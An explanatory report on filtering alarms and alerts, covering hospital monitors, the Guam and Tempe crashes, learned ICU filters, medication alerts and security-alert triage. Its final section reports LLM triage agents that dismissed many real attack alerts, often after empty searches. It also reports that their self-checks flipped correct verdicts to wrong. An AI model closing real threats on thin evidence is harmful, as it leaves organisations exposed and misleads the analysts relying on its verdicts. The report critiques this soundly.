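To check for harm, the team measured how much of each day the babies' oxygen levels were in the target range of 90–95%. The share was 50% both before and after. This was a sensible way to see whether nurses had let oxygen levels drift, but it could not reveal a missed emergency, because five minutes at a dangerously low level would change a baby's daily figure by about a third of a percentage point.

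An hour of observation before the changes gives a better clue. Of 131 alarms that stopped by themselves, staff had needed to act on three. If that share held for the nine alarms an hour that the new settings removed, each baby would lose about five useful alarms a day. With only three such cases, the true number could plausibly be anywhere from one to 14 a day. Some of those alarms might also have lasted long enough to sound under the new settings. McCauley and colleagues kept a high-priority alarm for readings below 80%, which limits the danger. They could have estimated the loss much better by observing for longer and recording how low the reading fell and how long each useful alarm lasted.

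In *Testing physiologic monitor alarm customization software to reduce alarm rates*, Ruppel, De Vaux and colleagues (2018) at Yale tested a program that prompted nurses to reconsider a patient's alarm limits. The prompt could appear after staff had silenced the same alarm five times within half an hour, or if the reading had been outside the limit for more than a fifth of that time. The targeted alarms fell by 4.7%, but oxygen alarms did not fall measurably. The team also reviewed deaths and resuscitations and found none linked to alarms, either before or after the program was introduced.

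This is a more direct check than time in range, but a weak test of a small change. With no alarm-related harm among 659 patients, the true proportion harmed could still be almost 0.5%. Reviewers may also overlook an alarm that never sounded. The prompt's design is also risky, because a patient who keeps crossing a limit may be getting worse. The program left the decision to the nurse, which is safer than widening the limit automatically. Staff of Philips, which makes the program, co-wrote the study.

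Shanmugham, Strawderman and colleagues (2018), in *Alarm-Related Workload in Default and Modified Alarm Settings*, had 30 nurses and nursing assistants look after three mannequins in a simulator. The response rate was 69% in the half who received 18 alarms and 87% in the half who received 11. All seven of the removed alarms were nonactionable, so removing them could not hide a real event. Hospitals cannot select alarms this precisely, because they do not know in advance which ones matter, as researchers do in a simulator.

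The higher response rate does not establish that people answered more of the actionable alarms. Both groups received the same eight actionable alarms. If everyone answered all eight, and the first group also answered about four of its ten nonactionable alarms and the second between one and two of its three, the response rates would almost exactly match those reported. Shanmugham and colleagues did find a lower workload and fewer errors with fewer alarms, which are real benefits. But they would have needed separate response rates for the actionable alarms to show that filtering prevents missed events.

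### The low-altitude warning at Guam

On 6 August 1997, Korean Air flight 801 hit a hill about three miles from the airport at Guam, killing 228 of the 254 people on board. The airport's approach radar had a minimum safe altitude warning, which alerts air traffic controllers when an aircraft is too low. According to the NTSB's *Controlled Flight Into Terrain, Korean Air Flight 801* (2000), the FAA had suppressed that warning almost everywhere around the airport.

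The system originally covered a radius of 55 nautical miles around the radar. In 1993 FAA technicians developed software that blocked all warnings within 54 miles. This left a ring one mile wide, with less than 4% of the original area and no coverage near the runway. Guam's controllers had submitted the change as a temporary way to reduce nuisance warnings, and the regional office approved it. When investigators asked why the change had taken this form, the FAA could not give the specific reasons. The FAA's *Boeing 747-300*, an account of the accident on the agency's website, refers only to "reliability concerns".

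The temporary rule took effect in February 1995 and was still in force two and a half years later. FAA evaluators noted it in July 1995, but only as information, so nobody had to correct it. New software in April 1996 contained the same exclusion, and an evaluation a year later did not mention it. A second radar system, which showed warnings only on a screen, did generate one for flight 801 about six seconds before the crash.

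The crew's errors came first. The part of the landing system that guides aircraft down at the correct angle was out of service, so the pilots had to descend in steps. The captain had prepared mainly for a visual landing and briefed the others poorly on the steps. He then descended too early through two minimum altitudes, and neither the first officer nor the flight engineer stopped him. He may have believed the aircraft was closer to the airport than it was. About 21 minutes before the crash, the cockpit voice recorder had recorded him saying he was sleepy.

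The NTSB gave the captain's poor briefing and flying, and his colleagues' failure to monitor him, as the probable cause. It found that his fatigue and the airline's inadequate training contributed to those failures, and that the suppression of the warning and the FAA's mismanagement of the system contributed to the accident. That ranking seems right, because the warning could not have corrected the approach by itself. A controller would have had to notice it and radio the crew, who would then have had to climb in time. But the warning was designed for this kind of mistake, and the tower controller had no other aircraft to handle.

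The FAA restored full coverage 17 days after the crash, once technicians adjusted the software to produce fewer false alerts. Controllers then got about 18 nuisance alarms a day, or less than one an hour. It is not clear how many the original settings produced, but by 1997 at least, the FAA had a workable alternative to blocking alerts across nearly the whole area.

### The braking delay in Tempe

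On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test car operated by Uber's self-driving division struck and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was driving itself, with a human operator behind the wheel. Its software delayed emergency action to avoid braking for hazards that were not there. A delay on a hospital alarm involves the same trade-off, since it reduces false alarms but postpones the warning when the danger is real.

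The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) found that the system detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly identified her as a pedestrian or predicted her path. According to Smart Cities Dive, the system kept switching its classification of her between vehicle, pedestrian and "other", and recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before impact. *Blind Spot*, a newsletter article, adds that each change reset the tracking of her movement. This resembles the run of 22 crossings above, in which one contrary sample restarts the count.

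Another second passed before the system alerted the operator that the car was slowing down. At 40 miles per hour, a car covers about 18 metres in that time. Braking at once would probably not have avoided the collision, but it could have made the impact much less severe. As a rough estimate, if the brakes took 0.3 seconds to respond and then slowed the car by 7 metres per second every second, it would have hit her at about 22 miles per hour instead of 39.

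Uber designed its system not to use emergency braking when braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and left the operator to brake in those cases. The company had also switched off the Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking without fully replacing them. The NTSB concluded that both decisions increased the risk.

Investigators judged that the probable cause was the operator looking at her phone. She looked back at the road about one second before impact, and an attentive driver would probably have had time to avoid the crash or reduce its force. Investigators also blamed Uber's weak safety culture, its poor oversight of operators and Arizona's insufficient oversight of testing. Herzberg was crossing outside a crosswalk and had drugs in her blood that can impair judgement. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had cut the number of people in each test car from two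 to one less than five months before the crash. Uber had thus reduced human supervision while relying on it to make up for a filter that held back the brakes.

After the crash, Uber made the Volvo's own safety systems available while the car drove itself. It also told investigators that its new software would have started braking more than four seconds before the impact. This is the company's claim about one known case. To judge whether the new settings were better overall, investigators would need to know how often the car braked unnecessarily, since false detections were the reason for the delay.

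## Learned filters for hospital alarms and medication alerts

A fixed delay treats all short alarms alike. A learned filter estimates how likely each alarm is to be true from the signals around it, including some that the alarm does not use. It is trained on past alarms that experts have labelled. Its errors are harder to predict than those of a fixed rule, because the only way to find out which alarms it will filter out is to test it on alarms already known to be true or false.

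### How a filter judges an alarm

A monitor sounds an asystole alarm when the ECG goes flat, either because the heart has stopped or because an electrode has come off. The filter takes the last seconds or minutes of every available signal, such as the other ECG leads, the pressure in an artery and the pulse wave from the oximeter. It checks the quality of each signal and measures the heartbeat separately in those that are clean enough. If the pressure wave shows a steady 80 beats a minute, the flat ECG is almost certainly a fault. The filter combines these comparisons into a score and dismisses the alarm if the score falls below a threshold.

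The website of a 2015 competition, *Reducing False Arrhythmia Alarms in the ICU* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015), provided a simple example filter that used fixed rules. The program measured heart rate from arterial pressure, or from the oximeter if there was no pressure signal, and dismissed the alarm if a good-quality pulse contradicted it. A stopped heart produces no pulse, which the quality check would rate as a poor signal, so the program dismissed an asystole alarm only when it found a good pulse. When the evidence was missing or unclear, the alarm still sounded.

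The organisers warned that this approach was particularly unsuitable for ventricular tachycardia and fibrillation. In ventricular tachycardia, some beats may be too weak to produce a pulse, so a normal pulse rate does not prove the ECG is wrong. A learned filter replaces the fixed rules with weights fitted to labelled alarms, and a neural network can also derive its own measurements from the raw signals.

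*From Motion Artifacts to Clinical Insight*, a 2026 paper on wearable heart monitors, points out that a strict quality check reduces false alarms but may miss a real arrhythmia that occurs while the patient is moving.

### The 2015 PhysioNet challenge

The competition let researchers compare filters on the same data. *The PhysioNet/Computing in Cardiology Challenge 2015* (Clifford, Silva and colleagues, 2015) describes how the organisers collected 1,250 alarms for five life-threatening rhythms from four hospitals in the United States and Europe. They released 750 for training and kept 500 hidden for testing, with no patient in both sets. At least two experts reviewed each alarm, and the organisers included it only if two-thirds of the reviewers agreed on whether it was true or false. This made the labels more reliable but removed the most ambiguous alarms, which a filter in a hospital would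 still have to judge.

Thirty-eight teams entered. In the real-time event, a program could use only the five minutes before the alarm. In the retrospective event, it also had the next 30 seconds. The scoring formula was

score = 100 × (true alarms passed + false alarms dismissed) ÷ (all correct decisions + false alarms passed + 5 × true alarms dismissed)

The fivefold penalty for missing a true alarm is mild for life-threatening rhythms. At the winning score of about 81, losing one true alarm lowered a team's score as much as letting through about four false ones. The worked case at the start counted one miss as equal to up to 1,700 false alarms. On the hidden test set, which had 157 true alarms and 343 false ones, a program that dismissed every alarm would have scored 30.4, only slightly below the 31.4 for one that dismissed none.

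| Entry | Data after the alarm | False alarms removed | True alarms lost | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Organisers' example program | None | 38% | 14% | 45.1 |
| Plešinger and colleagues, real-time winners | None | 88% | 8% | 81.4 |
| Fallet and colleagues | None | 77% | 6% | 76.1 |
| Plešinger and colleagues | 30 seconds | 88% | 5% | 85.0 |
| Fallet and colleagues, retrospective winners | 30 seconds | 80% | 1% | 85.0 |

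*Machine Learning and Decision Support in Critical Care*, a review, summarises these results as a fall in lost true alarms from 8% to 1% when the algorithm had 30 more seconds, but the two figures come from different teams. One team's loss fell from 8% to 5% and the other's from 6% to 1%. The retrospective event also used only half of the hidden alarms. If half of the true alarms were among them, a 1% loss is a single alarm, and the long-run rate could plausibly be as high as 7%.

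The extra 30 seconds would also delay treatment for a patient whose heart had stopped. Clifford and colleagues thought the delay might be acceptable and suggested reconsidering the industry guideline on how quickly an alarm must sound. A less risky design would sound convincing alarms immediately and hold back only doubtful ones.

A different team's program led in each of the five rhythm categories, and ventricular tachycardia was the hardest for the leading entries. Combining the 13 best entries by vote gave a real-time score of 84.3 and removed 90% of false alarms but also 6% of true ones. The organisers chose the number 13 after seeing the test results, so the combination might do less well on new alarms.

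### What a small loss means for lethal rhythms

The real-time winners removed about 302 false alarms from the test set and lost about 13 true ones, or roughly 24 false alarms for each true one. Leaving aside any effect on how staff respond, a hospital should accept this trade-off only if it considers a missed life-threatening rhythm less than 24 times as bad as a false alarm.

An overall loss rate can also hide the most dangerous errors. Only six of the 157 true alarms were for ventricular fibrillation or flutter, and 12 were for asystole. A filter that dismissed all six fibrillation or flutter alarms and made no other mistake would have lost 4% of true alarms and scored about 94, well above every entrant. Clifford and colleagues reported only the total losses, so readers cannot tell how many of the winners' 13 lost alarms were for these rhythms.

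In one month, five intensive care units that Drew and colleagues studied in San Francisco had about 368 true alarms for asystole or ventricular fibrillation. At the same loss rates, a filter would silence 29 of these alarms (8%) or about four (1%). These figures are rough because the two studies defined asystole differently and the true loss for these rhythms is unknown.

A filter that suppresses one true alarm may still catch the event, because several alarms may precede an arrest, as they did in San Francisco. If a filter suppressed 8% of true alarms independently, it would suppress three in a row about once in 2,000 times. But the errors are unlikely to be independent, because a filter that misclassifies a patient's heartbeat once will probably do so again. The challenge could not measure this because it used at most three alarms of each type per patient, at least five minutes apart, and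 programs classified each one separately. The organisers warned that using earlier alarms from the same patient could carry an error from one decision to the next.

Some alarms are much easier to check than others. The review *Artifact management methodologies for arterial blood pressure signals* describes a method by Zong and colleagues that compared blood pressure alarms with the ECG. The method rejected 98.2% of false alarms and only 0.2% of real ones. However, Zong and colleagues themselves judged which alarms were real, which is a weaker test than the challenge's hidden labels.

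### Newer results on ventricular tachycardia

*Computational approaches to alleviate alarm fatigue in intensive care medicine*, a 2022 review, found 28 publications on reducing false arrhythmia alarms, 20 of which came out of the challenge. More recent work often uses VTaC, a dataset that covers only ventricular tachycardia. It contains 5,037 alarms from three American hospitals, about 29% of them true.

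Papastathopoulos-Katsaros, Stavrianidi and Liu (2026), in *Physics-Informed Deep Learning for False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarm Reduction in the ICU*, report a real-time score of 85.1 on this collection, against 80.1 for the previous best. Their neural network uses only the ten seconds before the alarm. During training, it had to do a second task as well as classifying alarms, which was to reproduce the patient's arterial pressure through a simple model of blood flow:

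C × dP/dt = Q − P/R

Here P is the pressure, Q the flow from the heart, C the elasticity of the arteries and R the resistance further along. A loose electrode can produce a signal that looks like a dangerous rhythm on the ECG, but it does not affect blood flow. A network that relied on such patterns would therefore do worse at the second task.

*Reducing False Ventricular Tachycardia Alarms in ICU Settings* (Farayola, Michael and colleagues, 2025) also used VTaC, but its model had data from after the alarm. The table converts the rates that Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues give for each model into results for 1,000 alarms, 290 of them true.

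| Model | Data after the alarm | True alarms lost | False alarms that still sound, of 710 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous best real-time network | No | 23 | 105 |
| Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues | No | 12 | 97 |
| Farayola and colleagues | Yes | 17 | 14 |

The new real-time network suppressed about half as many true alarms as its predecessor and slightly more false ones. Farayola's model suppressed nearly all the false alarms, but a hospital could get that result only by delaying each alarm until the extra data arrived.

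The improvement in lost alarms is based on few cases. The test set was a tenth of the collection and contained about 146 true alarms, so the new network lost about six of them and the previous one about 12. The margin of 1.65 points that Papastathopoulos-Katsaros and colleagues give for their score measures the variation between five training runs. It does not account for the chance that the test set contained easier or harder patients.

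They credit the blood flow model for most of the gain, but that explanation is less certain than the gain itself. A version that reconstructed the pressure without any physics scored 84.2, and the gap between the two versions was smaller than the variation between runs. Only 36% of the recordings included arterial pressure. Removing the oximeter wave lowered the score by 4.9 points, and replacing it with random noise lowered it even more, by 6.4.

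A hospital could choose a safer threshold than the one that maximises the challenge score. If the scores of true and false alarms follow two bell curves of equal width, a threshold that suppressed only 0.5% of true alarms would still remove about 60% of false ones. That might be better than removing 86% of false alarms and suppressing 4% of true ones. But 146 true alarms are too few to confirm a loss rate as low as 0.5%.

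A filter that matched VTaC's labels perfectly would still let through many nonactionable alarms, because the labels record only whether the rhythm was real, and most of the real episodes in San Francisco were too brief to treat. A filter that uses only the seconds before an alarm cannot determine how long the episode will last, so it may suppress alarms for long episodes as readily as those for brief ones. In 2025, Klopfenstein and colleagues found no public dataset that recorded whether alarms were actionable, which makes it difficult to train a filter to identify the actionable ones.

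### Tests that hide the missed events

Islam, Hanif and Kim (2026), in *Performance evaluation of ARIMA, VAR, ANN, GRU, and LSTM*, tried to reduce false alarms by forecasting. Their best model predicted five vital signs an hour ahead and raised an alarm when the forecast showed a sharp change in any of them, such as a heart rate change of more than 18 beats a minute. In a simulation on stored hospital records, its false alarm rate was 38.4% lower than that of ordinary thresholds, and its sensitivity was 84.6%.

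Islam and colleagues describe the model's sensitivity as maintained, but ordinary thresholds had reached 90.3%. Of every 1,000 events, the model would miss 154 and the thresholds 97. The events were large changes in either direction between hourly averages, not emergencies, so a racing heart that slowed after treatment counted as an event, while a cardiac arrest lasting one minute might not. The comparison favoured the forecasting model because ordinary thresholds are designed to detect dangerous values, not to predict changes.

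The test data also came from later hours of the same hospital stays as the training data, whereas a system in use would have to work on new patients. The 38.4% figure is hard to interpret too. If "false alarm rate" means the share of alarms that are false, the results for ordinary thresholds imply an F1 score (a combined measure of sensitivity and predictive value) of 0.63, but the paper gives 0.53. Islam and colleagues say the system needs a prospective trial before anyone can claim it is ready for use.

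Misro, Sharma and Gowda's *Veritas-RPM* (2026) tested an alert filter for patients monitored at home by hospitals. They call it a multi-agent system, but each "agent" applied fixed rules to one kind of problem, such as a slipped probe or a low oxygen reading in someone with chronic lung disease. The system dismissed 82 of 98 cases (83.7%).

All 98 cases were synthetic false alarms, so the test could not show whether the filter would dismiss a real event. A program that dismissed every alert would have scored 100%. In three cases, signs of a probe fault conflicted with signs of a medical condition, and the system escalated all three. The test counted these as failures, although escalation is the safe choice when a real patient might be ill.

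Misro and colleagues acknowledge they generated the cases from the same categories of false alarm that the system was built to handle. Their next study will use 200 real cases, but none of its three success criteria measures the share of real events missed. The main criterion is at least 40% fewer false escalations than a single language model produces, and the others concern speed and the handling of conflicting signals. The study will exclude cases with incomplete signals, which are common when sensors fail.

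### Medication alerts and overrides

Hospital software also warns doctors when they order a drug that may be unsafe, for instance because of an allergy, a high dose or an interaction with another drug. A doctor who places the order anyway overrides the warning. Misro and colleagues, citing a 2017 study by Ancker and colleagues, report that doctors override more than 90% of these warnings in some settings.

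Alerts can be correct even when doctors override most of them. A doctor may override a correct warning about a drug interaction because the patient has taken both drugs safely for years, which makes the alert nonactionable. Another may keep the order but add a blood test because of the warning, so the alert was useful even though the software recorded an override. A third may dismiss a serious warning out of habit. Accepted alerts can also be wrong, and a doctor who follows one may withhold a drug the patient needs.

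A filter trained to predict overrides learns what doctors did, not whether they were right. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 alerts concern a real danger:

| | Doctor changes the order | Doctor overrides | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real danger | 30 | 20 | 50 |
| No danger | 70 | 880 | 950 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Suppose doctors override 900 alerts, 20 of which warned of real danger. Those 20 are only about 2% of the overrides, but they are 40% of all the dangerous alerts. A filter that predicted every override would dismiss all 900 alerts. Its measured accuracy would be 100%, yet it would miss 40% of the dangerous alerts. Those 20 alerts would also no longer appear on screen, so a more careful doctor could not act on them.

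How much harm comes from training a filter on doctors' overrides depends on why doctors make mistakes. If they override dangerous alerts at random, perhaps when they are tired, the filter can partly correct them, because it will learn that doctors usually heed this kind of alert and will keep showing it. But if nearly everyone overrides a particular warning, including for the few patients with failing kidneys for whom it matters, the filter will learn to suppress it for those patients too, making the shared mistake permanent.

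Expert review provides a better label. Hauskrecht, Batal and colleagues (2012), in *Outlier detection for patient monitoring and alerting*, used it to test a system that generated alerts from past care instead of filtering existing ones. They trained models on the records of 2,878 heart surgery patients to estimate how likely doctors were to order each drug or laboratory test for a patient in a given condition. An order, or a missing order, was suspicious if its estimated probability was low. The alert score was the lower of two values:

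alert score = min[1 − P(action | earlier condition), 1 − P(action | current condition)]

Suppose a doctor does not prescribe a drug that 95% of similar patients receive. The omission has a probability of 0.05, so its first value is 0.95. If the patient's condition then changes so that only 40% of similar patients would receive the drug, the second value is 0.40. The alert score falls to 0.40, which may be too low to trigger an alert. This step removes warnings that new information has made unnecessary.

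A panel of 15 critical care experts judged 222 alerts. They considered 25% to 66% of them worth raising, depending on the type and strength of the alert, and the share was highest for the most unusual decisions. This evidence is more convincing than an override rate because the experts judged the decision itself. But they reviewed only cases that had produced an alert, so the study could not measure how many errors the system missed. The system would also overlook any mistake that most doctors make, since a common mistake does not look unusual. The panel's judgements also did not establish whether showing the alerts would have prevented harm.

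### Filters tested where patients receive care

The challenge entries, Zong's method, the VTaC models and the systems of Islam and Hauskrecht were all tested on stored records, and Veritas-RPM was tested on invented cases. Only two systems were tried where patients were receiving care, and neither trial was designed to measure harm from dismissed alarms.

Bitan, O'Connor and colleagues (2012), in *Correlating data from different sensors to increase the positive predictive value*, installed new alarm definitions in the monitors of a ten-bed unit. The definitions combined data from several sensors to recognise conditions such as severe blood loss or a fast heart rhythm that affected circulation. Experts wrote the definitions as rules rather than using a learned model. The outcome of interest was the alarms' predictive value.

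*Context-Aware Alerting in Elderly Care Facilities* (Nahid, Ahad and Inoue, 2025) reports a seven-day study of 28 residents and four nurses in a care home. The system detected risky movements on video and used rules and a language model to choose which nurse, if any, to alert. The average alert load fell to 27.5% of what it would be if every nurse received every alert. Routing alone could account for most of that reduction, because sending each alert to only one of the four nurses would cut the load to 25% without dismissing any alerts.

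Nahid and colleagues also report that the false negative rate fell from 79% to 2.3%. The 79% is for the arrangement in which every nurse received every alert, and that arrangement could hardly have missed 79% of the dangers. The rate more likely measures whether each alert went to the expected nurse, so the 2.3% is not the share of falls that the system would miss. One of the system's rules dismisses an alert if the nurse is too far away to reach the resident in time. This spares the nurse a wasted trip, but the resident is still in danger and may need someone else to come.

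## Automated triage of security alerts

In a security operations centre, detection software compares network traffic and activity logs with a set of rules and raises an alert for each match. An analyst then triages each alert, either closing it or escalating it for a fuller investigation. Software can now do triage too, as filters do for hospital alarms, but the share of alerts that correspond to a real event is far smaller in security than in hospitals.

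Yang, Chen and colleagues, in *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?* (2024), measured the alerts at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, a research centre with more than 17,000 users and a security team of nine. Its network monitor raised an average of about 134,000 alerts a day between April 2018 and August 2020, and just under 25,000 a day between December 2020 and July 2022. By the later period, the centre had improved its rules and installed a router that automatically blocked the sources of some alerts. The router handled 45% of the alerts, leaving about 13,800 a day for people. Spending one minute on each would take 229 hours a day, or more than 25 hours for each member of the team.

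The table shows what caused the alerts in the later period.

| Cause | Alerts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Successful attack | 1,114 | 0.01% |
| Attack that failed | 3,948,645 | 27.4% |
| Legitimate activity that correctly matched a rule | 7,057,012 | 48.9% |
| Unknown | 3,422,763 | 23.7% |

Most of these alerts were nonactionable rather than false. About 2.7 million, for example, came from outside companies testing the centre's defences with its agreement. The 0.01% is a minimum, because the unknown alerts may include attacks that nobody recognised. The figure also comes from a single centre with an unusually open network, so a bank or government agency could have a different mix of alerts.

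Most of the real alerts also came from a single attack in November 2021, which produced 1,101 of the 1,114. The other two successful attacks in that period produced 12 and one. A filter that dismissed only those 13 alerts would miss 1.2% of the real alerts but 67% of the successful attacks. Most published tests of triage software count missed alerts rather than missed attacks.

Four of the 11 successful attacks between 2018 and 2022 never reached triage because they set off no relevant network alert. The centre learned of them from account holders or from other tools and contacts. In a noisy attack in November 2021, the first alert came two minutes after the intruder broke in, at 3:44 a.m., but it was 7:11 before an analyst recognised the attack and cut off the server.

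### Unanswered alerts at Target

In late 2013 thieves stole the details of about 40 million payment cards from the American retailer Target, along with personal information about up to 70 million customers. According to *A “Kill Chain” Analysis of the 2013 Target Data Breach* (2014), a Senate Commerce Committee staff report based on press coverage and expert analyses, Target "appears to have failed to respond" to several automated warnings.

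Antivirus software detected malicious behaviour on one of Target's servers around 28 November. On 30 November the attackers installed software there to move stolen data out of the network, and they updated it around midnight between 2 and 3 December. A second security product, from FireEye, reportedly raised an urgent alert both times. The data began to leave the network on 2 December, so a prompt response to the first FireEye alert might have prevented the theft. Target's officials testified that they did not know of the breach until the Justice Department contacted them on 12 December.

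This sequence fits alarm fatigue, but it would look the same if an analyst had read the alerts and wrongly judged them unimportant. FireEye's product could also have deleted the malware automatically, but the security team had not allowed it to. Better triage would have helped only if it had ranked these alerts above the rest, and a filter trained to copy the team's usual decisions might have closed them too.

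### Classifiers and groups

Security teams already remove some alerts with hand-written exclusions. According to *The Exclusion Ratchet* (2026), these exclusions accumulate and persist in collections of detection rules. A classifier instead learns from alerts that analysts have already closed or escalated. It uses features such as the rule that matched, the severity, the machines involved and the time. Like a learned hospital filter, it closes alerts that score below a threshold.

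Like a medication filter trained on doctors' overrides, a classifier trained on how analysts closed past alerts learns to copy their decisions, including their mistakes. Yang and colleagues point out that failed attacks are also difficult to label, because they look malicious but usually need no response. Labelling them as malicious in the training data will make the classifier escalate more alerts that nobody needs, but labelling them as harmless may teach it to ignore the same behaviour when an attack succeeds.

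*Finding Harmony in the Noise* (Roelofs et al., 2024) describes a model that combines weak signals from many alerts. At a company with more than 50,000 employees, it detected all 592 attacks and raised two false alarms. Even if the attacks were independent of each other, the true miss rate could still be about 0.5%. The result also covers only attacks that somebody had identified. The Illinois centre recorded 227 successful attacks in 20 years, so the two organisations probably define an attack differently.

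A second design saves analysts time by having them judge groups of alerts. *DeepCASE*, by van Ede, Aghakhani and colleagues, describes a system that takes as input a security event together with the events that came before it. A failed login after a password change means something different from one after a hundred failed logins. The software groups similar sequences, and an analyst labels examples from each group. If a new sequence resembles a labelled group, the software gives it that group's label. Otherwise, it sends the sequence to the analyst.

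If 10,000 sequences form 200 groups and an analyst reads five from each, the analyst reads 1,000 sequences, a reduction of 90%. But if one group contains 499 harmless sequences and one attack, five chosen at random have only a 1% chance of including the attack. If the analyst misses it and labels the group "harmless", that label would also apply to later attacks of the same kind. The method depends on the software distinguishing an attack from the routine activity it resembles, which is hard to learn when almost every example is harmless. *On the Effect of Ruleset Tuning and Data Imbalance* (2025), a follow-up study of DeepCASE, found that such an imbalance affected both the tool's classifications and its explanations for them.

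Grouping can also discard details that an investigator needs later. When an attacker scanned many machines, the monitor in Illinois merged the alerts into one that did not list the machines. To recover the list, Yang and colleagues had to search connection logs that the centre keeps for only two years.

### Ranking by accumulated risk

Risk-based alerting, which dates from 2018, is popular among users of Splunk, a log analysis product. Each alert adds points to the risk score of a user or machine, and an analyst reviews the case only when the score passes a threshold. *Can Risk-Based Alerting Mitigate Cybersecurity Alert Fatigue?* (Uetz, Bönninghausen et al., 2026) gives the example of a crashing PDF reader, a new user account and heavy outbound traffic. Each may not deserve a review by itself, but all three on one computer within a day could mean that malicious software is sending out data.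 The method needs no training data, and an analyst can see which alerts produced a score. It is weak against attacks that produce few alerts, such as the Illinois attack, which raised only one.

One organisation that uses the method reported that the share of its alerts that were true rose from 7% to 33%, and another reported that its alerts fell by 80%. Both results could come from a stricter threshold, which would also miss real events, and neither figure shows how many real events were missed.

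Uetz and colleagues carried out the first systematic evaluation. They ranked every alert by risk instead of using a fixed threshold, so that an analyst could start at the top and continue until time ran out. They scored alerts on five features: the severity of the rule, the number of other alerts around the same time on the same machine or account, the variety of those alerts, the rarity of the alert type and the irregularity of its timing. They tested the ranking on eight datasets, from one company network and four test environments. The attack in the company's data was also simulated.

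The combined score had an average area under the ROC curve (AUROC) of 0.92, where guessing scores 0.5, against 0.72 for severity alone and 0.87 for the best single feature. It also varied less between datasets, with a standard deviation of 0.09 against 0.21 for severity alone. This is good evidence that the other features contain information that severity does not. Data from the Illinois centre also support this, because the machines in all three later attacks had unusually rare combinations of alerts, though three attacks are a very small sample.

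AUROC averages a ranking's performance over every possible workload, but a team has time for only one, so an AUROC of 0.92 does not mean that analysts would find 92% of real alerts. The table shows three hypothetical rankings that all have this AUROC. If real alerts are very rare, reading the top 1% of the list means reading about 1% of the harmless alerts.

| Where the real alerts rank | Missed if analysts read the top 1% | Missed if they read the top 10% |
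|---|---|---|
| 92% at the very top, 8% at the very bottom | 8% | 8% |
| Scores of real and harmless alerts follow two equally wide bell curves | 63% | 24% |
| All just below the top 8% of harmless alerts | 100% | 0% |

For the Illinois team, the top 1% would be about 138 alerts a day and the top 10% about 1,380. If the scores follow bell curves, ranking by severity alone (AUROC 0.72) would miss 68% of the real alerts at the larger workload. The better ranking would miss only 24%, a very valuable improvement, but at the smaller workload it would still miss most of them. A SOC manager therefore needs to know the miss rate at the number of alerts the team can read. The manager also needs to know how long each alert takes, because Uetz and colleagues assumed that all alerts take the same time.

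*AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviews 87 core studies published since 2015. Only a small subset had evidence from working SOCs, and some of that came from companies describing their own products. Most of the rest used public datasets or simulations. The research therefore contains many promising designs but little evidence of how they perform after months of use on a real network. Ndichu and colleagues recommend that developers report how much of the queue a filter removes at a fixed miss rate. They also recommend training filters on earlier alerts and testing them on later ones, because both attacks and normal activity change.

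### Language-model agents

A classifier or a ranking uses information its designers chose in advance, while an agent built on a large language model starts with one alert and chooses its own searches. It might look for other alerts from the same machine, or check how often the rule that triggered the alert has matched that week. It then writes a verdict with its reasons and either closes or escalates the alert.

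In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) tested five common ways of organising an AI agent that triages security alerts. They replayed four days of recorded activity from a test network and gave each agent the same 1,247 alerts, of which 225 came from a staged attack. All five agents used GPT-4.1, released in April 2025, so newer models might do better.

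The agents passed only 8.5% to 14.0% of the alerts to analysts, but they dismissed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. The simplest agent, which ran up to three searches before answering, dismissed the fewest. Asking agents to check their own work made their verdicts less accurate. One agent corrected 16 wrong verdicts but changed 79 correct ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

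Many of the errors followed a search that found nothing. One agent dismissed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result may mean only that the agent looked in the wrong place or at the wrong time. Enbridge's control room staff made a similar mistake when they took the lack of telephone calls as evidence that the pipeline was intact. Four of the five agents also found fewer records before closing an alert than before escalating one, although closing it ends the investigation.

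Tsegai and colleagues then built their own agent, AIDA, to correct these faults. AIDA can dismiss an alert only after it finds evidence that the activity was harmless or completes a thorough search. Its language model works in three separate roles, proposing a verdict, challenging it, and then deciding or requesting more evidence. AIDA missed seven of the 225 attack alerts (3.1%) and escalated 18.4% of all alerts. It cost about 11 cents per alert.

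This is a large improvement, but the test was easier than it sounds. Two rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones. Someone who knew this could have escalated every alert from those two rules and closed the rest, missing five attack alerts and escalating no harmless ones. AIDA missed seven attack alerts and escalated 12 harmless ones. The shortcut would fail on a network where ordinary visitors also cause web server errors, and AIDA's task would be harder there too.

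The 3.1% average miss rate also mostly reflects one kind of alert. AIDA caught 217 of the 220 alerts from the two main stages of the attack, in which the attacker searched websites for hidden pages and weaknesses. It missed four of the other five, including one of the two about an intruder gaining administrator rights, which is usually far more serious than a search for weaknesses. Five alerts are too few to estimate a miss rate, but the average doesn't show that AIDA catches these other kinds of alert.

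Debate between the roles does not seem to explain the low miss rate. In a smaller test with 54 attack alerts, the role that proposes verdicts missed four when it worked alone, the same number as the full system, and used less than a fifth as much text. Adding the other roles reduced the number of harmless alerts escalated from five to one. More careful instructions about evidence may explain the low miss rate, but the experiment did not isolate their effect. The designers had adjusted the instructions using 170 other alerts from the same network, so AIDA may have been fitted to that network. On a second network, it missed one of about 20 attack alerts, which is encouraging but compatible with a true miss rate of up to about 25%.

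The choice of model mattered even more. With the same design and the same 54 attack alerts, one small open model caught 9% and another of similar size caught 93%. A SOC that changes its model therefore needs to test the whole system again, even if nothing else has changed.

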